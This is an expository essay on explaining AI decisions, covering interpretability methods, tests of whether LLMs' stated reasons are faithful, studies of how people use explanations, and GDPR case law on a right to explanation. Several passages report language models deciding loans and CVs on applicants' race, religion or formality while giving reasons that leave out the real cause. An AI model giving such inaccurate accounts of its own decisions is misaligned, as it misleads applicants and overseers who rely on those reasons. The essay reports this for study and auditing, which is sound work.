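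*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses small classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question came from the prompt or from training. The classifiers attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the prompt when either source would have been enough, and 92 percent to training when the model knew the answer and the prompt held only an unrelated passage. They did worse when researchers put the exact words of the answer in an unrelated passage, so matching words can cause errors.

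A CV is harder to analyse this way because the prompt contains the name of a university, but the model learned in training what that name suggests. Deleting the name removes the effect of both the prompt and the training.

### Following the decision through the model

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a passage in the prompt may affect the decision only through a sentence in that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this with a graph that links each piece of generated text to the parts of the prompt and the earlier text that influenced it. In one example, two sentences of the prompt held the relevant facts. The graph included both, while an existing method missed one.

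The attribution graphs that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025 go inside the network. Their nodes include *internal features*, which are patterns of activity in the network and not inputs. The method works roughly like this:

1. Train a more readable substitute for part of the network, in which only a few internal features are active at a time.
2. Run the prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later ones and to the chosen output token.
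3. Drop the weak links, and have people label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them.
4. Change a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". Deleting words from the prompt can't reveal an intermediate step like this. But the substitute leaves some of the computation unexplained, and only someone with access to the network's weights can build it. A CV has hundreds of words, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand a graph even for a prompt of tens of words.

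A narrower technique has worked on real CVs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, averaged a network's internal activity over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and took the difference as a direction for race. They did the same for gender. For every CV, they then set the activity along each direction to the midpoint of its two averages. If the averages were 0 and 4, for example, they would set it to 2. In four models with public weights, this reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5.

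The edit can also help to interpret an experiment. In these models, a link to a historically Black college raised an applicant's chance of an interview, but a college can signal prestige and region as well as race. The gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the race direction, which they had found in an unrelated set of texts, so race was probably a large part of the explanation. The edit also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer would have to suspect race beforehand, because the method only tests a hypothesis the employer already has.

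### Agreement between methods proves little

Computing SHAP values for internal features would take much less computation than changing the features one by one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) compares the two approaches on film reviews and GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

The researchers broke down the activity in one layer into 32,768 internal features and trained small classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones using these features. They then computed attributions for the classifiers' outputs. To measure real effects, they strengthened each of 116 features inside the language model and recorded how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted. These are the correlations for the more complex of the two classifiers:

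| Method | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times distance | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the first two figures for size remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The three methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, so similar rankings from all three were not a good reason to trust them.

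In another test, the researchers edited the reviews, so they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, about 79 percent of the time a feature that had responded to the edit got a higher attribution than one that hadn't. When they deleted the word that carried the opinion, this fell to 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. A missing qualification on a CV might be similarly hard to find among a model's internal features.

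The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because the attributions explained the classifiers while the interventions measured the language model. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the classifiers and the language model. The study also covers only one layer of one small model and doesn't test attribution graphs. Its warning about agreement between methods still seems sound, since methods that share assumptions can make the same mistakes.

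### The reasons a model gives

Users can also ask a language model to explain its own decision, which takes almost no effort and requires no special access. Researchers test these explanations by changing one detail of the input, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that detail.

Karvonen and Marks changed only the signal of race or gender on CVs given to Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it recommended interviews for Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often than for White and male ones. The change flipped the decision on 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

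Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for details that affect a model's decisions but seldom appear in its stated reasons. One language model proposes details that might matter, such as the tone of an application, and for each detail writes pairs of inputs that differ in it. The system reports an effect if it is statistically significant and the tested model cites the detail in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions.

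Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It justified the rejection by treating the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, but justified the approval by saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. Two other models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points without mentioning the formality.

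These effects are small, and about a third of those reported have confidence intervals that include zero. The pairs can also differ in more than the intended detail, though a filter removed 42 percent of the proposed details for this reason. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, their system detected 85 percent of the biases.

Mentioning a detail doesn't prove an explanation is honest either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, but sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant to the loan, which the test still counts as a mention. A model that listed every fact on the CV would never omit a cause, but its list wouldn't show which facts affected the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore rewards a model during training only when it mentions a detail that changed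 the decision or leaves out one that didn't.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, three models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent. If an employer collects yes-or-no decisions and requests reasons later in a separate run, the reasons may come from a process that would have decided differently.

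According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), the Dutch data protection authority, in draft guidance from April 2026, does not accept a language model's account of its own output as a valid explanation under European data protection law. The authority gives the example of a model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This explanation is true and justifies the answer, but it does not describe how the model arrived at it.

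The strongest reply comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly profiles of patients, employees and bank customers from existing datasets. Five other language models saw the first case and the decision, and predicted the decision in the second case, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

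$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 percent is a gain of a third. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also produced larger gains than explanations from other models that had reached the same decision. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings.

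A model's own explanations have a small advantage over those of other models. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with those of other models. Across the five model families, another model's explanation provided between 88 and 95 percent of the gain from the model's own. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which is close to what the Dutch authority objects to.

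Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, killing the four men.

These results are compatible with the hidden biases. An explanation can correctly give the main reasons for a decision but omit a detail that changes the decision in three cases out of 100. It would score well when predictions are averaged over many cases, though a rejected applicant might care most about the omitted detail.

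A model can also explain a decision with a counterfactual, an edited version of the input meant to change that decision. This kind of explanation is easier to check because the model can be run on the edited input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models' counterfactuals this way and found that larger models more often produced edits that changed their decisions, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. An employer could run the same check before giving an applicant a counterfactual.

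### One CV, screened twice

Suppose an employer's model rejects a CV with a first name common among White American women. Someone changes only the name, to one common among Black American women, and the model recommends an interview.

This pair of runs establishes very little. If the model recommends an interview in half of all runs, two runs on an identical CV will disagree half the time. So the employer runs each version 100 times and adds some controls:

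| Version of the CV | Interviews in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original name | 42 |
| Replacement name | 61 |
| Other names from the first group | 38 to 47 |
| Other names from the second group | 55 to 64 |
| Original name, five more years as a manager | 93 |
| Replacement name, five more years as a manager | 95 |

A gap of 19 or more between the first two rows would occur by chance less than once in 100 such comparisons, so the name is a model cause for this CV and prompt. The next two rows show that the effect depends on the group rather than on one particular name. If names within each group had ranged from 35 to 65, the employer could have concluded only that the model responds erratically to names. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) uses the same control, and also swaps characters and removes line breaks to test whether a model reacts to any change at all.

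Suppose every rejection gave too little management experience as the reason. That reason would be true, since the last two rows show that experience matters a great deal. But it can't explain the gap, because both versions of the original CV list the same experience.

It takes many CVs to show how the model treats applicants in general. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of CVs for 6,006 job postings. The groups can be compared by counting the pairs where the decision differs. If 60 out of 1,000 pairs favour the second group and 25 favour the first, the second group's interview rate is 3.5 percentage points higher. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if names made no difference. Counting is harder when the model writes a summary for a recruiter instead of making a decision, as in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), because someone first has to decide what makes one summary more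 favourable than another.

The applicant now knows that her name led to 19 fewer interviews per 100 runs than the other name. But the employer ran her CV only once before rejecting her, and the model would still have rejected her in 39 out of 100 runs under the other name. She can't find out whether her name caused that first rejection, however many more times she runs the model.

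## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

The woman whose CV the employer's model rejected now knows that her name lowered her chances, but this helps her only if she can act on it. Everyone who favours any kind of explanation assumes that it will help somebody make, check or contest decisions better. Explanations are supposed to help loan officers notice the model's mistakes and refused applicants notice the bank's. Researchers can test this assumption in trials with people, just as critics of explanations want them to test the systems in trials.

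### Four kinds of help

Studies of explanations measure different things and often report all of them as success.

| Outcome | Usual measure | What it would mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Questions about the model, or ratings of how clear the explanation is | The loan officer knows which facts lowered the score |
| Trust | Ratings on a scale | The officer or the applicant has confidence in the score |
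| Correct reliance | Decisions in cases where the researchers know the right answer | The officer follows right scores and overrides wrong ones |
| Successful challenge | Complaints or appeals that correct a mistake | An applicant gets a wrong refusal reversed |

People's ratings of explanations are the easiest evidence to collect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on explanations of medical scans, classed only eight studies, about 16 percent of the total, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people who weren't medical experts to one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as clear and trustworthy, but a survey like this can't show whether the maps would have improved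 diagnoses.

### Rejecting wrong advice

Even a rise in accuracy can be misleading, because an explanation may simply make people more willing to agree. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and an explanation makes loan officers more likely by *d* to follow its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, their accuracy changes by

$$pd - (1-p)d = (2p-1)\,d$$

Consider a model that is right 80 percent of the time, and an explanation that makes officers agree with it 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. The officers' accuracy rises by 6 points, even though they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. In a study that includes only correct advice, the same explanation seems to improve accuracy by the full 10 points.

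*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that clinicians were more accurate with explanations, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice might have different effects.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did include wrong advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI help and six with it. For three of those six, the advice came from a standard model, and for the other three from a model with a systematic bias. About half the clinicians, chosen at random,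 also saw image-based explanations of the advice.

Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows how that changed:

| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

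The researchers estimate that the explanations restored 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost because of the biased advice. The 95 percent interval for this improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even with a 7.2-point improvement, the clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so clinicians had the clue they needed. An explanation can therefore be faithful enough to expose a fault and still fail because its readers don't recognise the fault or don't act on it.

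Heat maps added little to good advice either. In an experiment covered by the review of medical scans, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction, and to 88.5 percent when the heat map was added. The gain from the heat map amounts to about 7 more correct readings out of 875 and wasn't statistically significant.

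A supporter of feature attribution could fairly object that a heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced a model, while a loan officer would get named facts, which are easier to check. Of these experiments, the closest to the loan officer's case is *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), in which Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. Three of the scores were accurate, and the other three were 40 percent too low. Half the participants also received explanations of the individual scores.

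Participants corrected the wrong scores to some extent, but those who saw explanations corrected them less than those who didn't. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a participant would see what had counted against an applicant, look it up in the CV, and find that it didn't justify such a low score. When the scores were accurate, the explanations made little difference.

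One reason may be that a true statement about a feature can make a bad score sound sensible. If an applicant left her last job after seven months, it is reasonable to count "short time in last job" against her, but the reader can't tell from that explanation whether she should have lost 5 points or 30. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that explanations can make people feel they understand and persuade them that the output is good.

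Other experiments have had different results. Hunsicker and colleagues cite some in which explanations helped people detect errors and others in which explanations increased reliance on wrong advice. The problem also extends beyond explanations. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, cites a recent meta-analysis which found that people and AI working together often do worse than one of them would alone. A bank that counts on its loan officers to catch the model's mistakes should therefore test whether they do, with and without the list of features.

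### Accepting a decision

The person affected by a decision has a different problem from the loan officer, because the decision has already gone against her and she has to choose whether to accept it.

In a 2026 experiment, 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports that on a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

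The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The general explanation reduced it almost as much as the specific one, even though a litigant can't tell from a general explanation whether the court made a mistake in her own case. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from something other than learning the grounds for the ruling.

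The researchers attribute much of the link between explanations and trust to respect. People who received an explanation felt that the court took them seriously, and this feeling accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link. But people who trust a court for other reasons may also be more likely to feel respected by it, so the percentages don't prove whether the trust or the feeling of respect came first.

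The press release presents the weaker intention to appeal as good news for the courts' legitimacy. It is good news only if the rulings are right. The release doesn't mention varying whether the ruling was correct, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people, wrongly in 100 cases, and every wronged person who appeals succeeds:

| Explanation | Rightly ruled against who appeal | Wrongly ruled against who appeal | Total appeals | Mistakes corrected |
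|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 400 | 40 |
| One that reassures everybody | 30% | 30% | 300 | 30 |
| One that helps people to see whether they have a case | 20% | 60% | 240 | 60 |

Both explanations reduce appeals. The reassuring one leaves 10 more people with a wrong ruling, while the informative one leaves 20 fewer. A court that measured only appeals or only trust couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

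A defender of the court could reply that respect is worth having whether or not anybody appeals. Someone who lost fairly may be better off knowing why, and a court that gives her reasons treats her as a person who can judge them. This is a good argument for giving reasons, but only if they are true and relevant to her case.

### Reasons that contain nothing

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested with 4,250 people in Germany whether an empty reason makes a decision seem fairer. Each participant read about three decisions by public authorities: an asylum seeker's request to move to another city, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application to a master's course. They rated the fairness of each decision on a seven-point scale. In half the groups an official had signed the decision letter, while in the others the letter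 stated that the decision was fully automated.

Five versions of the letter differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the first version gave no reason. The second stated only that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations. The third gave the general rule, which concerned the capacity of the chosen centres. The last two also included something about the mother's own application. One stated that the centres she had chosen were full, and the other that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

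Here is how much each reason raised the fairness rating compared with no reason, averaged over the three settings:

| Reason in the letter | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| General rule | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| Rule and the cause in this case | +1.22 | +0.82 |
| Rule and a counterfactual for this case | +1.10 | +0.74 |

A sentence that gave no information made decisions seem fairer, but when the decision was automated, its effect was only about a quarter that of a specific cause. Specific reasons also narrowed the gap between human and automated decisions, from at least 0.47 points to about 0.2. Causes and counterfactuals did about equally well overall, though people preferred the cause in the daycare case.

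These figures support giving each applicant reasons from her own file. But they are only ratings of fairness, and the participants could not check whether the daycare centres were really full, so an equally specific but false reason might have been rated just as fair.

### What legal experts found missing

Lawyers who know data protection law should be better than most people at using an explanation to contest a decision. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked some of these lawyers to assess explanations of a refused loan. The researchers contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

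The experts imagined that they were legal advisers inside a bank. Its model, trained on records from southern Germany, refused anyone whose risk score wasn't below 0.5. Everyone saw a SHAP chart of which features mattered across all customers, plus two of these three explanations of an individual refusal:

- a SHAP chart for the customer
- DiCE, a method that lists several altered files that the model would have approved
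- LORE, a method that gives one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval

The chart of the whole model fared worst. The experts wanted to know how much each fact had weighed in this customer's case, and one asked about the training data and the percentage at which the bank considers someone high-risk. They found the customer's own SHAP chart confusing, with one calling it "too difficult for me", and several wanted plain text instead.

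DiCE did somewhat better. A small majority of the experts thought it would help a customer contest the refusal, since she could check that the bank had entered her data correctly and see what would improve her chances. But the experts wanted to know how the method had chosen its examples, and most didn't think DiCE would help her check whether the decision was lawful and fair. Some experts found LORE hardly helpful, while others found it clearer than the rest. Its critics wanted to know what would happen if a circumstance other than the one in the rule changed.

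Two interviewees asked for a justification, which none of these methods supplies. An attribution can show that a customer's savings lowered her score, but not why a bank may treat savings that way or which law allows it. One interviewee remarked that most of these explanations don't contain the arguments a person would want to make. Causal and counterfactual explanations have the same problem as attributions, because they too describe how a decision came about, while an appeal often depends on whether the decision was permissible.

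The experts also judged explanations of two refusals, one of a customer who really was a high risk and one of a customer the model had misjudged. Their answers hardly differed between the two cases. That makes sense if both customers deserve an equally good explanation, but it does not show whether any of these explanations would help someone discover that a refusal was wrong.

So small a study can reveal problems but can't show how common they are. Only four people assessed LORE. If two out of four randomly chosen experts approve of a method, the share among all experts could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent. And if one expert in ten would raise a certain objection, the chance that none of nine would raise it is

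$$0.9^{9} \approx 39\%$$

These experts weren't a random sample, either. State and colleagues recruited them through their own professional network, and most were academics. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. Still, the study shows that several well-informed lawyers struggled with standard displays, which should worry any bank that plans to send the same displays to its customers.

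### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

The flexible approach assumes that people need fuller explanations when more is at stake. It would help to know first whether people use AI advice better when they care more about the result.

Johnson varied the stakes directly but showed participants no explanations. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right in 28 of 40 cases. For 24 participants, the disease was mild and they could earn a £1.50 bonus by getting 75 percent right. For the other 28 participants, the disease was life-threatening and they could lose part of a £4.50 bonus if they got less than 90 percent right.

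The participants with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis with AI support but weren't more accurate, and they followed wrong advice more often. When participants had been right on their own and the AI then gave a wrong diagnosis, the typical participant kept the right answer 42 percent of the time at low stakes and 33 percent at high stakes, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

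Extra time seemed to help only when little was at stake. In the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time (an odds ratio of 3.09). For the high-stakes group, we multiply this by a further ratio of 0.32, which gives

$$3.09 \times 0.32 \approx 0.99$$

Johnson describes the result as people deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberate. By this calculation, extra time made almost no difference when the stakes were high, which is disappointing but less alarming.

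The experiment may not have changed the stakes much. Both groups gave the task the same median rating for importance, 5 out of 5. The high-stakes group also had to reach a harder target, so its behaviour might reflect pressure to score well rather than concern about the disease. No real patient was at risk. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people will automatically catch more errors when a decision matters.

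There is less evidence about how the stakes of a decision change what people want explained. One of the legal experts thought more significant decisions call for more detail. Most questionnaire respondents wanted the same information whether the bank approved or refused the loan, but that comparison is between outcomes rather than stakes.

Henning and Langenbach's three settings also differ in how much is at stake, although the researchers didn't choose them to test this. Giving the cause raised fairness ratings by 1.46 points for the daycare place, 0.96 for the master's course and 0.63 for the asylum seeker's transfer. If living near his sister matters most, giving a reason raised ratings least where the stakes were highest. But the letters also gave different kinds of reasons, so we can't tell whether the stakes caused the difference.

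On sensitivity, Singh and colleagues' findings about unwelcome advice suggest that the topic matters, but they concern what people find polite, not whether a tactful explanation makes people less likely to notice a mistake.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would have to include wrong decisions, and explanations that look right but contain no useful information. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a trial that included the second of these. Clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw an explanation in which the researchers had secretly shuffled the features and their contributions. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense. The trial covered only 10 cases, but a bank could use the same method on a larger scale.

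Suppose a bank gives its loan officers past applications whose outcomes it knows, some with a right score and some with a wrong one. Each officer is randomly assigned to see one of the following:

- the score alone
- the score and a vague sentence about the bank's lending policy
- the score and its real attributions
- the score and shuffled attributions
- the score and a counterfactual

The main results would be how often officers reject wrong scores and how often they accept right ones. If officers did no better with real attributions than with shuffled ones, they would be responding to the list's appearance rather than its content. If they did worse with both kinds of list than with the score alone, the bank should stop showing the lists.

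Whether explanations help applicants needs a separate test. Researchers could give each participant a personal file and a refusal letter, with an error planted in half the files, such as an income with a digit missing. They would then count how many participants find the error and get the refusal reversed, and how many complain without grounds. They could run both tests at low and high stakes, and with ordinary and embarrassing decisive facts, to see whether the explanation should change with the stakes or with how embarrassing the fact is.

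Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose officers reject 40 percent of wrong scores without an explanation, and the bank wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 50 percent. For two groups and independent decisions, the number of wrong scores needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

That makes 770 in total. The bank would need about four times as many, roughly 3,080, to detect a 10-point difference in the explanation's benefit between low and high stakes. Each officer could judge several applications, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the bank would learn less from 10 decisions by one officer than from one decision by each of 10 officers.

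## What the law requires as impact and data sensitivity rise

Banks have to write refusal letters, and the law limits what those letters can leave out. Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds for impact, so a person can demand an explanation once a decision can affect them seriously enough. Rules on sensitive data mainly restrict which decisions an organisation may automate and which facts it may use, and they rarely entitle anyone to a longer explanation.

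### When an effect counts as significant

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the best-known threshold. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must then provide safeguards, which under the contract and consent exceptions include at least the right to ask for a human to step in, give one's own view and contest the decision.

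The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Our applicant therefore meets the threshold if nobody at the bank considered her file. Other cases are less clear, such as software that selects tax returns and benefit claims for checking. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), advises in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that light and regular checks that people expect don't normally affect them significantly.

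The test applies to one decision at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many decisions. For example, if a website shows 50 job adverts mostly to men, no single advert is likely to meet the test.

A bank can also stay outside Article 22 by having a loan officer decide, as long as the officer does more than approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this option in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

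### What sensitive data change

The GDPR lists special categories of data, including health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Under Article 22(4), an organisation can't base an automated decision on them unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Even then, the organisation needs suitable safeguards.

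Income and debt aren't on the list of sensitive data, even if applicants find them embarrassing. Suppose the bank's model also starts using whether the applicant receives sickness benefit. That reveals something about her health, so the contract exception is no longer enough. Without her explicit consent or a suitable law, the bank has to stop using that fact or have a person make the decision.

Proxies can fall under the same limit. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that information counts as special category data if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, as a spouse's name can. It's less clear how strong the link must be when a model only picks up a correlation between neighbourhood and ethnicity.

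None of this requires the bank to write a longer letter, but people have a right to see their data and to learn which data went into an automated decision. Singh and colleagues' levels of explanation would let an organisation give someone only the decision if mentioning a protected feature seemed too hurtful, but that reason alone wouldn't be enough under the GDPR.

In a Finnish case, a lender's software rejected a man's loan application. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker, according to PPC Land's report on Dutch draft guidance that cites the case. He could change neither fact, but the explanation started a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms. Neither sex nor mother tongue is on the GDPR's list of special categories, so a lender that was careful only about listed data could have missed the problem.

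### The dispute over a right to explanation

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives anyone a right to have a decision explained. Article 22 mentions the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision, but not a right to an explanation. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which can't create duties by itself.

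Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Sceptics read this as a right to a general description of the system, which an organisation could write before anyone applied. They point out that the same sentence refers to the "envisaged" consequences of the processing, which suggests a forecast rather than an account of one person's case.

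Supporters of a right to explanation replied that nobody can contest a decision properly without knowing the grounds for it. They also noted that people can use Article 15 after a decision, when the organisation has a result to explain.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy.

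CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019, a federal court ruled that its explanation wasn't enough for her to understand her score.

The ruling was final, but CK still didn't get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had told her nothing new. She took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency owed her. The expert thought it should disclose at least:

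- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court had good reason to want this check, because the information the agency gave CK showed that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

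The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation has to describe the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so that they can give their view and contest the decision. It has to do this even if the calculation is complex.

The expert's list wouldn't have been enough by itself. According to the Court, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. Our bank's formula is simple enough to explain in a few sentences. But a bank that used a neural network would break the rule if it sent an applicant only the network's weights, even if they told her everything about the calculation.

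The Court then suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and attributions alone wouldn't supply it. But the remark is only an example of what a national court may accept, so it neither requires counterfactuals nor rules out other forms of explanation.

If the agency gave CK one result and the phone operator another, the judgment also requires the agency to explain how it obtained the result it gave the operator.

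The Court also addressed the agency's trade secret and the other people's scores. It held that an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had by generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

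The Court of Justice interprets EU law but doesn't decide the dispute itself, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains. The Vienna court still had to work out what CK should receive, more than five years after she won the ruling she was trying to enforce.

### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026, the AP published a 31-page draft on how to put this right into practice. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A *general* explanation covers how the organisation makes such decisions, which kinds of data it may use and how much weight the factors carry overall. The organisation gives it to everyone, usually before the decision, for example on the application form.

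A *personal* explanation covers one person's case, and the organisation gives it on request. It must include the data that mattered to the decision, how much each factor weighed, any intermediate steps such as scores or categories, and how the data connect to the outcome. The AP expects an answer within a month, or within three months in complex cases if the organisation announces the delay within the first month. It recommends giving a short overview first and the details in a second layer.

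How hard this is depends on the model. PPC Land describes the AP's scale, which runs from insightful to opaque:

| Position on the scale | Examples | What the organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Insightful | A few rules, a small regression model or a small decision tree | Describe the steps directly |
| Can be made transparent | Many rules, regression with many variables, large trees and some neural networks | Add factor weights or counterfactuals |
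| Opaque | Systems with many inputs that interact in irregular ways | Probably nothing that is sufficient |

The AP's example of an insightful model predicts house prices in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. The model is easy to explain because equal changes in the input have equal effects, the effect always has the same direction, and few factors interact. Our loan formula has the second property and nearly the third, but equal changes in its inputs don't always have equal effects because its two factors interact.

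For the middle group, the AP mentions SHAP and LIME for calculating factor weights but doubts they are enough. It cites an interdisciplinary study that found no available technique complete enough for a person to check a decision, so organisations may have to add their own context. The legal experts who assessed SHAP charts for State and colleagues also wanted more than the charts gave them.

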